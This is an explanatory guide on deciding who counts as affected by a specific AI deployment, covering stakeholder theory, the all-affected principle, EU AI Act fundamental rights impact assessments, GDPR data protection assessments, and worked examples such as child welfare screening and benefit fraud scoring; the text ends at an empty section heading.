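# How to decide who counts as affected by a specific AI deployment

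## What it means to be affected, and what the list is for

Before an organisation puts an AI system to use, it often has to state whom the system will affect, usually as a list of groups with a note of what may happen to each. Drawing up this list is part of scoping, when an assessor decides which parties and effects an impact assessment will cover. An impact assessment is a documented study, usually made before launch, of what a deployment may do to people. A deployment is one AI system that one organisation uses for a stated purpose, in a stated place and period. The EU AI Act requires certain organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA).

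In 2015 the child welfare office of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, asked for proposals for a tool to help it direct public resources to children at risk of severe harm. It ended up with a risk-scoring system for its screeners, who decide which reports of possible abuse need a closer look. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) counts it among the most thoroughly studied algorithms in any public agency.

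A list of the system's users would contain the screeners and perhaps their supervisors. A list of the people it helps to judge is far longer, because it includes the children named in reports and the parents whose home an investigator may visit. Other people's interests change too, including those of siblings and of grandparents who might take a child in. Less obviously, families whose reports scored low are also affected, because if the office has a fixed number of investigators, visiting other families leaves less time to visit them.

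| Role | Meaning | Example in child welfare screening |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The organisation that develops an AI system and supplies it | The team that builds the scoring model |
| Deployer | The organisation that puts the system to use in its own work | The county office |
| Affected party | A person, group or organisation whose interests or rights a deployment changes or is likely to change | Screeners, children, parents, other families |
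| Decision subject | A person about whom the system produces a score, prediction or decision | A child with a risk score |
| Non-user | An affected person who does not operate the system or hold an account with it | A parent |
| Indirect stakeholder | Someone affected by a system without interacting with it | A grandparent who might take the child in |
| Downstream agent | An organisation or AI agent that acts on a system's output and so carries its effects further | An outside agency that takes referrals on the strength of the score |

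The roles overlap. A child with a score is a decision subject and a non-user at once.

### Who counts as a stakeholder

Most current definitions go back to *Strategic Management* (1984), a book on corporate strategy in which R. Edward Freeman used "stakeholder" for every person or group that "can affect, or is affected by" what a corporation sets out to achieve. Freeman wanted managers to think about employees, customers and suppliers as well as owners. Applied to a scoring tool, his definition covers two different groups: the families the tool affects, and anyone who can affect the tool, such as an official who can cancel the contract or a newspaper that campaigns against it.

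Max Clarkson, another management scholar, replied in 1994 that there is no stake without risk. On this view, a stakeholder either has put something of value into the firm or faces a risk created by the firm's activities. The families therefore stay on the list, but the newspaper does not. Clarkson's test is useful because the assessor has to write down what each group could lose. It is less useful for finding people who stand only to gain, and an assessor needs to know about them too, because one group's gain can be another's loss.

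Software designers learned of the idea through value sensitive design, a method from the mid-1990s for bringing human values into technical work. Its founders kept "affected by" but dropped "can affect". In *Value Sensitive Design*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning (2006) define direct stakeholders as the people or organisations who interact with a system or its output, and indirect stakeholders as all other parties affected by its use. Their example is computerised medical records, whose designers considered insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses but gave too little attention to patients' privacy.

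"Indirect" therefore describes distance from the machine. It is no guide to the size of the effect. A parent in Allegheny who never sees the score would probably count as an indirect stakeholder, although few people have more to lose. (Only "probably", because one could argue that a parent who opens the door to an investigator is interacting with the system's output.)

One study that Friedman, Kahn and Borning describe shows what an assessor can miss by considering only the users. Researchers covered an office window with a large screen showing the same view live, and measured workers' heart rates to help test whether the screen did them as much good as the real view. The camera also showed people walking through the plaza outside, who did not know they were being filmed. The team surveyed 750 of these passers-by and interviewed 30. More women than men were worried about their privacy, and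 the difference held whether the pictures went to a nearby office or to Tokyo, and whether one person watched or millions did.

The same authors concede that for some designs every human being is arguably an indirect stakeholder. As a rule of thumb, they give priority to people whom the system affects strongly and to large groups whom it affects somewhat. Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017), in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, also want designers to give reasons for the groups they include and those they leave out. This advice is sound, but it ranks people without setting a cutoff. A cutoff is even harder to set for public-facing AI, since many people contribute to such systems merely by being online. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, ask whether this makes everyone a stakeholder.

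### The all-affected principle

Political theorists have argued over the same difficulty for decades. According to the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea to a maxim in Justinian's law code and its modern use to the political scientist Robert Dahl. The principle is attractive because it seems to settle who "the people" are in a democracy. A vote cannot settle that, because someone would first have to decide who may vote.

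Robert Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) argues that nationality and territory make sense as a basis for an electorate only because neighbours' interests tend to interlock. If so, the interests themselves are what matters. For example, a government's fishing quota binds only its own fishermen, but it also changes the prospects of foreign fishermen.

Goodin then concluded that, in principle, virtually everyone should have a vote on virtually everything, which many people find absurd. If the voters are those whom the decision actually affects, nobody can draw up the electoral roll in time, because who is affected depends on what is decided. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, illustrates the problem with a choice between two options, one of which would change only A's situation and the other only B's. Whichever option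 wins, both A and B had something at stake. The coherent version of the principle must therefore include everyone whom any of the options could possibly affect. But a dollar or an hour spent on one thing could have gone to anything else, so every person on Earth has a possible interest in nearly every decision.

The argument applies to AI deployments with little change. In Allegheny, the score threshold for sending an investigator determines which families get a visit. An assessor who considers only the chosen threshold will overlook the families a different threshold would have reached. The list should therefore cover all the options still open, including not deploying at all.

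Some of Goodin's critics count fewer interests. Mark Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024), counts only essential interests in self-development and self-determination. This shortens the list considerably, though someone still has to judge which interests are essential. Zoltan Miklosi, in *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* (2012), objects that arguments from the principle to global democracy leave unclear what is wrong with being affected. The owner of a café that loses customers to a better one is affected but has no obvious complaint.

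Goodin and Lagerspetz disagree about whether including too many people does any harm. Goodin thought it didn't, because people with nothing at stake would vote at random and their votes would cancel out, leaving those with real interests to decide. Lagerspetz points out that real voters act on prejudice, on mistakes about their own interests and on a wish to run other people's lives. If a thousand affected people shared a vote with a million unaffected ones, the million could outvote them. Lagerspetz seems right, and the point holds for consultations as well as elections.

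Weighting each person's influence by how much they stand to lose gives whoever chooses the measure of "affected" a good deal of control over the result. Lagerspetz notes that Swedish and Finnish local elections once gave voters between 1 and 100 votes according to the tax they paid. Defenders of such systems argued in part that public decisions had a greater effect on people with more property.

The most useful reply for AI deployments is to vary what being affected entitles a person to. Fung and Gray describe a range of influence that runs from a vote down to a duty on decision makers to review the effects of their decisions. In a later chapter, *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), Goodin allows that distant people might vote only on the kinds of law that systematically affect them. Lagerspetz defends a weaker right to be heard, which may mean a right to be informed, to be consulted, to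 complain or to sue. Nobody proposes a worldwide vote on a county's screening tool, so there is no need to choose between giving everyone affected a vote and giving them no say.

### People who have a say without being affected

In *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026) make a different argument against definitions based on effect. They imagine a tool that judges use in sentencing to predict whether a convicted defendant will reoffend. They state the position of value sensitive design as two premises: a person is a stakeholder if and only if they interact with the tool or are affected by it, and designers should value a person's perspective if and only if that person is a stakeholder.

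If the tool overestimates the risk of reoffending, more people go to prison and the owner of a for-profit prison earns more. The owner is affected, so designers should value the owner's perspective, a conclusion Ajmani and colleagues regard as plainly wrong. A legislator never uses the tool. Legislators might count as affected because the tool affects their voters, but then a legislator elected for life would not count. They might count because it could one day be used against them, but then a corrupt legislator would have a stronger claim than an honest one. To rule out both arguments, Ajmani and colleagues imagine a "divine alien legislator", legitimately elected by the people of Earth but living light years away, where nothing on Earth can affect it. Under the two premises, designers have no reason to consult this being about anything.

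They remedy this by borrowing the criterion of legitimacy from management theory. A person meets it, and so counts, if the system has a moral or contractual obligation to them. They conclude that this criterion excludes the prison owner and includes the legislator.

The legislator example is a sound objection to the two premises, but a weaker one to Freeman, whose "can affect" already includes anyone with the power to forbid the tool. Most of the trouble comes from the second premise, which treats a list of the people the tool affects as a list of the people whose opinions count. Without that premise, both puzzles are fairly easy to resolve. An assessor has good reason to record that a prison owner profits when the tool errs, but no reason to invite the owner to help design it. The legislator belongs on a separate list of people with authority over the deployment.

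The remedy also has a gap. In the formal version of their argument, Ajmani and colleagues infer that the legislator is a legitimate stakeholder from the fact that the people elected the legislator. Their new definition requires an obligation to the legislator, but they never show that there is one. They also set aside the basic obligations owed to all people in order to exclude the prison owner. A passer-by on camera in a plaza may be owed only those basic obligations, and would then be excluded too.

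### Harms and impacts

A group can be on the list and still be left out of the assessment, because assessors measure impacts rather than the harms people suffer. Metcalf and colleagues use "impact" to mean a stand-in for harm that the parties to an assessment have agreed to work with. It is usually the difference between the world with the project and without it. For example, environmental assessors estimate how much pollution a project will add to a river, but that estimate doesn't include the harm, which is the illness of someone who drinks the water.

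The most troubling example from Metcalf and colleagues is Facebook's role in the conflict in Myanmar, which the consulting firm Business for Social Responsibility assessed with Facebook in 2018. The firm's report listed impacts on rights such as security and privacy, including the risk that Facebook might fail to remove accounts that incited violence. By their count, the report mentioned genocide twice, both times in connection with something helpful Facebook had done or could do. It did not mention the refugee crisis, in which some 650,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh.

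The choice of measure can remove people who were put on the list at an earlier step. Suppose that assessors in Allegheny define the impact as a difference in error rates between racial groups. That figure includes only children with scores, so it leaves out a grandmother or a family whose visit never took place. Metcalf and colleagues urge assessors to keep impacts as close as they can to actual harms, drawing on the knowledge of affected communities. In practice, that means writing down the harm to each party before looking for a measure. If no measure exists, the document should still describe the harm in words.

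### Five uses of the list

An organisation may use its list of affected people to assess risks, consult them, notify them, hear their complaints and compensate them. Some of these tasks need a broader list than others, and legal definitions of an affected person add further limits.

An assessment needs the widest definition of "affected". Adding a group takes some thought, but leaving one out may mean that nobody examines its risks before launch. A possible effect is reason enough to include someone, so Goodin's expansive reading is roughly right here, although it is unworkable for elections. The assessor can then use the rule of thumb from value sensitive design to choose which groups to study first.

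Consultation calls for a narrower list, for the reason Lagerspetz gives. If the county surveyed all residents about its tool, replies from families who had been through an investigation would be outnumbered by the rest, so the county has to seek those families out. Some people on the list cannot easily speak for themselves. Friedman, Kahn and Borning recommend that advocates represent groups, such as children, whose members cannot do so. Officials with authority over the deployment should also take part, whether or not it affects them.

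Notification is limited by whom the deployer can identify and reach. The county can write to a parent whose child is named in a report. But nobody knows which family missed a visit because another family scored higher, so the best the county can do for that family is a public notice.

For complaints, though, a list fixed in advance does damage. It leaves out the people the assessors overlooked, and a deployer that hears only from listed groups will not find out whom it missed. It is better to let anyone come forward and then ask how the system has affected them. But many institutions hear only those who can prove an effect, as Lagerspetz observes. Courts apply a similar filter through standing, the legal entitlement to bring a claim.

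Compensation needs the narrowest list, since it goes to people who have suffered a loss. Goodin found the "actually affected" reading circular, but that problem disappears after the decision has been made, because by then there is a fact about who lost what. Goodin even suggested compensation under international law as a workable substitute for the worldwide vote. The remaining obstacle is proving the loss. A family that the tool wrongly flagged can point to the investigation, but a family that lost its place in the queue has no evidence and may not know that it lost anything.

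## What official assessment forms ask for

Most official forms are meant for the first of these uses, assessing risks. Their wording matters because a busy deployer will probably list only the people a form mentions. A grandmother with no record in the system will be left out if the form mentions people whose data the system handles, but she should be included if it mentions everyone the system is likely to affect. Different forms also apply to different organisations, and many deployers are not legally required to fill in any of them.

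### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

The most explicit duty to list affected people is in the EU AI Act's *Article 27*. It concerns high-risk systems, which the Act defines largely through a list of sensitive uses in its Annex III, such as recruitment, education and public benefits. Before first using such a system, a deployer covered by the article must carry out a FRIA with six parts:

- (a) the process in which the deployer will use the system
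- (b) how long and how often the deployer will use it
- (c) the categories of people and groups "likely to be affected by its use in the specific context"
- (d) which risks of harm those categories face, given what the provider has disclosed
- (e) the arrangements for human oversight
- (f) what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain

Point (d) covers only risks to the categories in point (c), so if a deployer reads (c) in a way that excludes a group, the analysis of harm will exclude that group too.

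The line refers to "natural persons", the legal term for human beings as opposed to companies and other organisations. "Groups" could cover a neighbourhood or an ethnic minority, but it is doubtful that it covers a charity or a small business. The words "its use" exclude people affected only by the making of the system, such as the workers who labelled its training data.

"Likely" is the hardest word to apply. Suppose a fraud-detection system covers 10,000 benefit claimants, and each has a 1 in 500 chance of being falsely accused. No single claimant is likely to be accused, but about 20 of them will be. Since the article refers to categories, it makes more sense to ask whether someone in the category is likely to be harmed. Even then, the test is narrower than the one suggested earlier for risk assessment, which included anyone who might be affected.

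The phrase "in the specific context" should stop a deployer from copying a general list from the provider's brochure. A hospital in a town with many recent refugees has different patients from one elsewhere, even if both buy the same product. But the article also lets a deployer in similar cases rely on an earlier FRIA or a provider's assessment. Any group the earlier assessors overlooked could then be missing from the new list too, unless the deployer notices and adds it.

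The European Parliament's June 2023 version of the duty would have required deployers to set out the specific risks to marginalised people and vulnerable groups, according to A&O Shearman's *Zooming in on AI*, but the final article refers only to categories in general. *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025) examines whether the assessment model is adequate for people who are vulnerable or whose disadvantages overlap. The word "categories" makes overlaps easy to miss. A deployer that lists women and migrants separately may never check how the system treats migrant women, who could fare worse than either group as a whole.

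### Which deployers have to do it

Public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, must carry out a FRIA for every high-risk use in Annex III except critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the water supply. Any organisation must also carry one out if it uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance.

Most private employers therefore have no such duty. If a public hospital and a supermarket chain buy the same product to rank job applicants, only the hospital has to write down who the product is likely to affect, even though applicants face the same risks at both.

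It is less clear which private organisations provide public services. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, a training module from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), gives the example of a private hospital that uses AI to decide which patients to treat first. The network of Europe's national human rights institutions (ENNHRI, 2025) asked the Commission to clarify the point. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum, so national authorities may demand more of public bodies than the Act does.

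A deployer's list of affected people is more useful if outsiders can read it, because people who were left out can then notice. ECNL explains that public bodies must publish a summary of their assessment results in an EU database, but banks and insurers need not. Systems for policing, migration and border control go into a part of the database that only the authorities can see, so the people those systems affect will have little chance to correct the list.

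### The draft template

Every deployer that must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment will have to use a standard questionnaire. The European Commission's AI Office has drafted it with help from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, and the Commission is inviting comments until 15 January 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, 16 November 2026). The duty begins on 2 December 2027. It was previously due to begin in August 2026, the date given in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), a call for stronger assessments by the Spanish consumer federation CECU.

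The draft follows the order of Article 27, so deployers describe their process before they identify the people affected. This order is sensible because a good description of a process shows who is waiting for something at each step. An accompanying explanatory notice gives guidance on which deployers must do the assessment, when they must do it, and how it relates to the provider's own obligations.

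The Office also asked deployers to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to try the draft on one of their own systems. If too many volunteered, it planned to choose a balanced mix of uses, organisations and member states. The trial should show whether deployers can answer the questions. To find out whether the answers are complete, someone would have to compare them with what affected people would have written.

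*Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights* (Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues, 2025) combines an unofficial questionnaire with a risk matrix and tests them on a case called LoanLens. In the questionnaire, which MediaLaws (2025) published, the deployer first answers eight questions about the system, including exactly how many times it will run. The part about people then opens with "Who are the affected persons?" and goes on to vulnerable groups.

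Asked an open question about who is affected, a bank that thinks only of loan applicants will list only them. The follow-up question about vulnerable groups may lead the bank to divide applicants by age or disability, but probably not to add a guarantor who would have to repay the loan. Because the answers reflect what the deployer already knows, the official template will need prompts or examples to help identify people the deployer has overlooked.

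### Consulting representatives

Deployers could fill some of these gaps by asking people outside the organisation. Recital 96 of the EU AI Act encourages them to involve representatives of the groups likely to be affected, independent experts and civil society organisations. A recital, which is part of a law's preamble, helps courts interpret the law but creates no duty of its own. ECNL therefore advises civil society groups to demand a role, arguing that a deployer cannot assess all the potential impacts without them.

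A deployer can invite representatives only of groups it has already thought of. Organisations that work with many kinds of people, such as a legal advice centre, are useful because they may know of groups the deployer has missed. If the deployer consults people only after it has settled the list of affected groups, they will mostly discuss risks to themselves. ECNL recommends involving outsiders at the scoping stage, when they can still say who else should be included.

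### The data protection impact assessment

The data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is older than the FRIA and covers far more of the private sector. Under Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must carry one out before it processes personal data in a way likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The supermarket that has no duty under Article 27 would probably still need a DPIA to rank job applicants.

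Article 35 describes the people at stake in three ways. The duty to carry out a DPIA arises from risks to "natural persons" in general. The assessment must then cover risks to "data subjects", the people whom the data are about. Finally, the safeguards must take account of data subjects and "other persons concerned". Someone with no data in the system therefore counts when an organisation decides whether it needs a DPIA and when it designs safeguards, but it is unclear whether they count when it analyses the risks. The organisation should also seek the views of data subjects or their representatives where appropriate, but the law does not extend this to anyone else.

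This wording covers many non-users. The passers-by whom researchers filmed in a plaza would be data subjects if anyone could recognise them, even though they had never heard of the screen. But a child whose family loses a benefit may have no data in the system.

A DPIA should consider every right that the processing may put at risk. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a guide for researchers who apply for EU funding, reports that in practice organisations pay limited attention to rights other than data protection. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), the guide's explanation is that assessors justify their decisions using the categories of data protection, which obscures the reasoning about other rights. The same habit would narrow a list of affected people, because those categories start from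 the people in the data.

Article 27 increases this risk slightly, because a deployer whose DPIA already meets part of the new duty may refer to it in the FRIA or copy in the relevant parts. This saves work and does no harm for a description of the system, but copying the list of people can do harm because the two laws define them differently.

In 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, proposed a draft template for data protection impact assessments (DPIAs). Industry critics object that it goes beyond the law. A template cannot create new legal duties, so the objection should be considered separately for each question. It would be a weak objection to a question about people other than data subjects, because Article 35 of the GDPR mentions them.

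### Canada, the United States and international standards

Since 2020, the Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required Canadian federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Officials fill in an online questionnaire, which scores their answers and assigns the system one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as outside review and more human involvement in decisions.

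The directive applies to systems that make, or help to make, administrative decisions about people's legal rights, privileges or interests. Officials therefore start with the department's clients, and one question they must answer is whether those clients are particularly vulnerable. The directive's impact levels also cover communities, the economic interests of organisations and the survival of ecosystems. But an official who overlooks a badly affected group may score the impact too low, and the whole system then gets weaker safeguards.

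In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires federal agencies to do an impact assessment for "high-impact" AI. This is, roughly, AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects rights or safety. The memorandum gave agencies a year to comply. It does not bind states or counties, so it would not cover Allegheny's tool.

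The memorandum replaced one from 2024 that directed agencies to consult affected communities, including underserved ones. The 2025 text refers instead to end users and the public. For a tool like Allegheny's, the end users are the screeners, and the families would have to make themselves heard as members of the public. In this case, the new wording worsens the problem Lagerspetz raised about outnumbered voters.

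In November 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted HUDERIA, a voluntary method for assessing the effects of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. One of its four parts sets out steps for identifying and engaging stakeholders, including affected people, while most of the other forms just provide a box for listing who is affected.

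ISO/IEC 42005:2025, a voluntary international standard, has the widest wording. It gives guidance on assessing how a system's intended and foreseeable uses affect individuals, groups and society. A conscientious organisation could use it to identify almost anyone affected, but a hurried one could write "society" without naming anyone.

| Instrument | Who completes it | Who counts | Who may drop out |
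|---|---|---|---|
| FRIA (EU AI Act) | Public bodies, private providers of public services, users of AI for credit scoring or life and health insurance; from December 2027 | Categories of people and groups likely to be affected | Organisations; people with a small chance of serious harm |
| DPIA (GDPR) | Any organisation whose data processing is likely to pose a high risk | Mainly data subjects | People with no data in the system |
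| Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Canada) | Federal departments | Clients first, then communities, organisations and ecosystems | People affected by systems that play no part in administrative decisions |
| M-25-21 (US) | Federal agencies with high-impact AI | People and organisations whose rights, safety or access to services depend on the output | People affected by output that plays only a minor part in a decision |
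| HUDERIA (Council of Europe) | Anyone, voluntarily | People whose human rights the system may affect, with democracy and the rule of law | People whose loss is hard to describe as a matter of rights |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Anyone, voluntarily | Individuals, groups and society | Any group the organisation does not name |

The Digital Services Act, another EU law, separately requires large online platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services.

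### What the guidance adds on scoping

Because the forms leave so much to the deployer, several organisations have written advice on how to fill them in. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, is mainly for public authorities. It divides the work into five phases. In the first, the deployer decides which system and context of use to assess, who will do the work and whom to consult. The deployer then uses scenarios to identify risks, decides whether to go ahead, and monitors the results. Consultation, the fifth phase, runs alongside the others.

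In the training module, ECNL suggests that migrant organisations consulted about a welfare fraud detection system could point out language barriers, mismatched documents and informal housing arrangements. A standard list of protected characteristics would include "ethnic origin" but not "people without a formal tenancy". The second category is more useful here because it describes how the system is likely to go wrong.

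ECNL also says that a strong FRIA considers less intrusive options, including no AI. This fits the earlier advice that the list should cover all the options still open. None of the six points in Article 27 mentions alternatives, so a deployer could comply with the article while considering only the system it has already bought.

Mantelero's guide starts from rights instead. An annex gives examples of how AI can affect people's rights under 35 articles of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Going through the articles one at a time is a good way to find affected people, because each right belongs to someone. One example is a companion robot for schoolchildren. The rights of the child apply, and so does the freedom of education. In the Charter, that freedom includes parents' right to have their children taught in line with their convictions, so parents count as affected even if they never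 see the robot.

The assessor then rates the risk to each right as low, medium, high or very high. As Rijo describes it, the rating combines the likelihood of harm, the number of people exposed, the severity of the damage and the difficulty of undoing it. Mantelero does not allow averaging across rights, so mild effects on some rights cannot offset a severe effect on another. But the number of people exposed depends on the list of who is affected, so an assessor who misses a large group will rate the risk too low, as in Canada.

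The guide is a limited source on the law because it is presented as advice to research applicants rather than official EU guidance, and it does not mention the postponement of Article 27. It still matters to researchers in practice, because its checklist instructs ethics reviewers to ask for an assessment if a proposal lacks one.

*The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) sets out the key elements of a model template. Catalonia's data protection authority, APDCAT, has gone furthest in turning such ideas into something an official can fill in. In October 2026 it released a free desktop program that rates four risk indicators for each affected right (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*).

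The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, a Catalan network of data protection officers, combines a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) in one 64-page document. An official starts with the personal data, the processing operations and the AI system, then lists the "actors involved in the processing", and only then considers whether the project needs a DPIA and a FRIA. The DPIA part has a heading for the opinion of data subjects.

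A combined document saves a small municipality from describing its system twice. Its order is a weakness for scoping, however, because the official considers fundamental rights only after the document has described the project in terms of data. The simplest remedy is to start a new list of people for the FRIA and compare it with the first list afterwards. Deployers seem to need this step, because they tended to define the scope narrowly in pilot assessments in Spain, according to CECU.

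### One deployment, two lists

Suppose a European city uses an AI system to choose which housing benefit claims to check before it pays them. Officers can check 200 claims a month, and each check delays payment by several weeks. The provider trained the system on the city's claims from the past five years.

An official filling in a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) identifies whose personal data the system uses. The claim form contains the names and incomes of the claimant and any other adults in the home, as well as the landlord's name and bank details. The training data describe thousands of former claimants. The system also logs which officer opens each file.

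For the FRIA, the official instead follows the process to see whom it affects. A fraud check delays the benefit payment, so the rent may be late, which affects everyone in the home, including children who appear on the form only as a number. If people hear that the city is looking for fraud, some who are entitled to the benefit may not claim it.

| Party | On the DPIA list? | On the FRIA list? |
|---|---|---|
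| Current claimants | Yes | Yes |
| Former claimants in the training data | Yes | Only if they are likely to claim again |
| Officers who check claims | Yes, because the system logs their work | Yes, if it changes their work |
| Private landlords | Yes, because the form names them | Yes, if late rent is likely |
| Children in the home | Not as data subjects, unless the data identify them | Yes |
| People who decide not to claim | No | Yes, if the city has reason to expect this |
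| A housing association that is owed rent | No | Doubtful, because it is an organisation |

Each list includes people the other leaves out. Former claimants have an interest in what the city does with their records, even if they never claim again. People who stay away from the benefits office have lost money, but the system holds no data about them. If the city copies its DPIA list into the FRIA, it will leave out both them and the children. It would do better to work through the process first and then add anyone who appears only in the data.

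The housing association might be waiting for rent from dozens of tenants at once, but neither EU form gives the official a clear reason to record it. The Canadian directive's impact levels would, because they include the economic interests of organisations.

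## Building the first list of affected parties

With most of these forms, the deployer has to work out how to find the people affected. One way is to describe the deployment in detail, then trace its inputs and outputs to the people they come from or reach. Other methods, from checklists to language models, can add people this tracing missed. An overlong list does little harm at this stage, because the deployer can later remove people and explain why.

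In an invented example, a city pays benefits to 60,000 households and wants to find those that receive more than they should. It buys a system that gives every household a fraud risk score each month. Caseworkers review the households with the highest scores and refer some to investigators.

### Describing the deployment

A fuller description of a system brings more affected people to mind. If the city describes its system only as "a tool for detecting fraud", the only people who come to mind are fraudsters and the staff who catch them. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022), a form for the company's own product teams, has fields for a system's purpose, the places and languages it will cover, how it will reach customers, and its data. For each intended use, the team records who will use the system, for what task and where. The team also chooses one of five descriptions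 of the staff's role, which range from only responding to alerts to having to approve each output.

Two additions make the form more useful for finding affected people. It has no field for volume, so a deployer should note how many cases the system will handle and over what period. The deployer should also describe the human steps in more detail, especially those after a member of staff approves an output, because much of the harm may happen then. In the city, these later steps include the home visit, the suspended payment and the appeal.

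| What to describe | The city's answer (invented) |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Choose which households to check for overpaid benefits |
| Place | The whole city, including two districts where many residents speak little of the official language |
| Period | Two years, with new scores every month |
| Volume | 60,000 households scored, 250 investigations a month |
| Data sources | Benefit records, five years of past investigations, employers' wage reports, water meter readings for every home in the city, calls to a fraud hotline |
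| Human steps | A caseworker reviews each high score. An investigator visits the home and may question neighbours. The office can suspend payments for up to six weeks. Claimants can appeal. |
| Foreseeable misuse | Staff treat a high score as proof, staff look up people they know, another department asks for the scores |
| Options still open | Checks on a random sample, or no system |

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* (2022) recommends that a team look for foreseeable misuse by listing every use it can think of, however outlandish, and then sorting the list into intended uses, unsupported uses and misuse. In the guide's worked example, an imaginary team designs a system that predicts how long patients will stay in hospital, to help allocate beds and schedule nurses' shifts. But an insurer could use the same predictions to refuse to pay for longer stays, which would harm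 patients in a way that bed allocation would not.

Microsoft's procedure may miss people whom only misuse would harm, because a team builds its table of stakeholders from the intended uses and only later considers how misuse could harm each stakeholder. In the city, one such person could be a caseworker's former partner, who has never claimed a benefit but whose new address is in the water company's data. It is safer to search again for affected people when considering each serious misuse.

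### Tracing routes

The next step is to identify whom each item in the description affects. For a data source, this includes the people described in the data and those who supplied or recorded it. For example, a hotline record describes the person accused, but it can also affect the caller, because an investigator's questions may reveal who called.

Outputs take longer to trace. A caseworker who sees a high score opens a file and refers the household to an investigator. The office suspends payments during the investigation, so the landlord may get the rent late, as in the housing benefit example. At each step, the assessor asks who acts next, what they do differently because of the score, and who is affected by that difference. The assessor can stop when the next event would have happened the same way without the system.

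It is easy to forget people who are affected by the resources the system uses, such as those who live near its data centre. The system also uses staff time, so if caseworkers spend two days a week reviewing scores, people who have just applied for a benefit may wait longer for their first payment, even though the system has never scored them.

For each party, the assessor should record the route in one line, such as "water reading → high score → home visit → lodger". If the city then decides not to buy the water data, it can see which parties to reconsider. A written route also lets someone else check a decision to leave a party out. In Microsoft's hospital example, the team drops past patients from the list because the training data about them are anonymous and the system cannot affect them once it is in use. That reasoning holds only if nobody can identify the patients from the data. A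 privacy specialist would know what to test if the route from old records to past patients were written down.

The hospital example also shows when to split a group. The team lists emergency surgery patients separately from scheduled ones because staff are under more stress in emergencies and the model may predict less accurately when a patient has no medical history on file. Similarly, the city should separate claimants with steady wages from those whose hours change every week, since irregular income can look like undeclared income.

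Tracing takes little effort, and it is the only one of these methods that produces a reason for each entry. But the quality of the list depends on how well the assessor knows the process. A manager who has never been on a home visit may not know that investigators talk to the neighbours. Tracing also starts from what the system does, so an assessor can easily miss people who change their behaviour just because they have heard about the system.

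### Role checklists

A checklist of roles helps with the first problem because it prompts the assessor to think of kinds of people the process description left out. Microsoft's checklist has ten prompts. Six are for what it calls direct stakeholders: end users, the people the system evaluates, its owners, its builders, the team that oversees it, and malicious actors. The other four are for bystanders, people associated with other stakeholders (such as family members), communities, and regulators and civil society organisations. Microsoft advises teams to find at least one stakeholder for each prompt, and to consider a prompt even if it seems irrelevant at first.

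In the city, the prompt "bystanders" would probably make someone think of neighbours, and "associated parties" would probably make them think of claimants' children. But six of the ten prompts concern people who build, own, operate, oversee, regulate or attack the system, so a team can fill more than half the table without thinking about the public. None of the prompts clearly covers people who lose out because staff spent their time elsewhere, or people who decide not to claim.

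A checklist takes a meeting or two to complete. Microsoft recommends at least one session for each activity, with colleagues from different fields. The template's stakeholder table has ten rows, and a hurried team may well stop after filling them, even though Microsoft encourages longer lists in the guide.

### Workshops with staff

A workshop lets the deployer learn what its own staff know. An experienced caseworker could tell the city that some checks reveal underpayments, so certain households would gain from a high score. The workshop takes a few hours of several people's time.

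Staff are less likely to think of people they never meet. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) argue that people who start from a blank page use up their effort on familiar risks, such as privacy and security, and overlook indirect ones.

Müller, Hussain and Grundy (2022), in *So who is impacted anyway*, looked at the working conditions behind such omissions by interviewing seven software professionals with 3 to 30 years of experience. The interviews covered the case of Robert Williams, whom US police arrested after a facial recognition system wrongly identified him as a wanted man. Six of the seven agreed that the industry needs to deal better with indirect stakeholders. The obstacles Müller and colleagues identified were customers' expectations, limits on time and money, a culture that puts technology first, and a lack of practical methods.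 One interviewee recalled that technical experts had rejected her methods for studying people's needs as "academic". Two who worked in more strictly regulated industries said their customers were usually aware of ethical issues, especially privacy, fraud and security.

The study's seven participants were recruited through professional networks, so it cannot show how common these attitudes were. The lack of methods is also less of an excuse now, since Microsoft released its guide a month after the conference where the study appeared. Pressure from customers and deadlines is harder to relieve, which is a good reason to put the list in the project plan, with time set aside for it, before the contract is signed.

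### Local organisations and referrals

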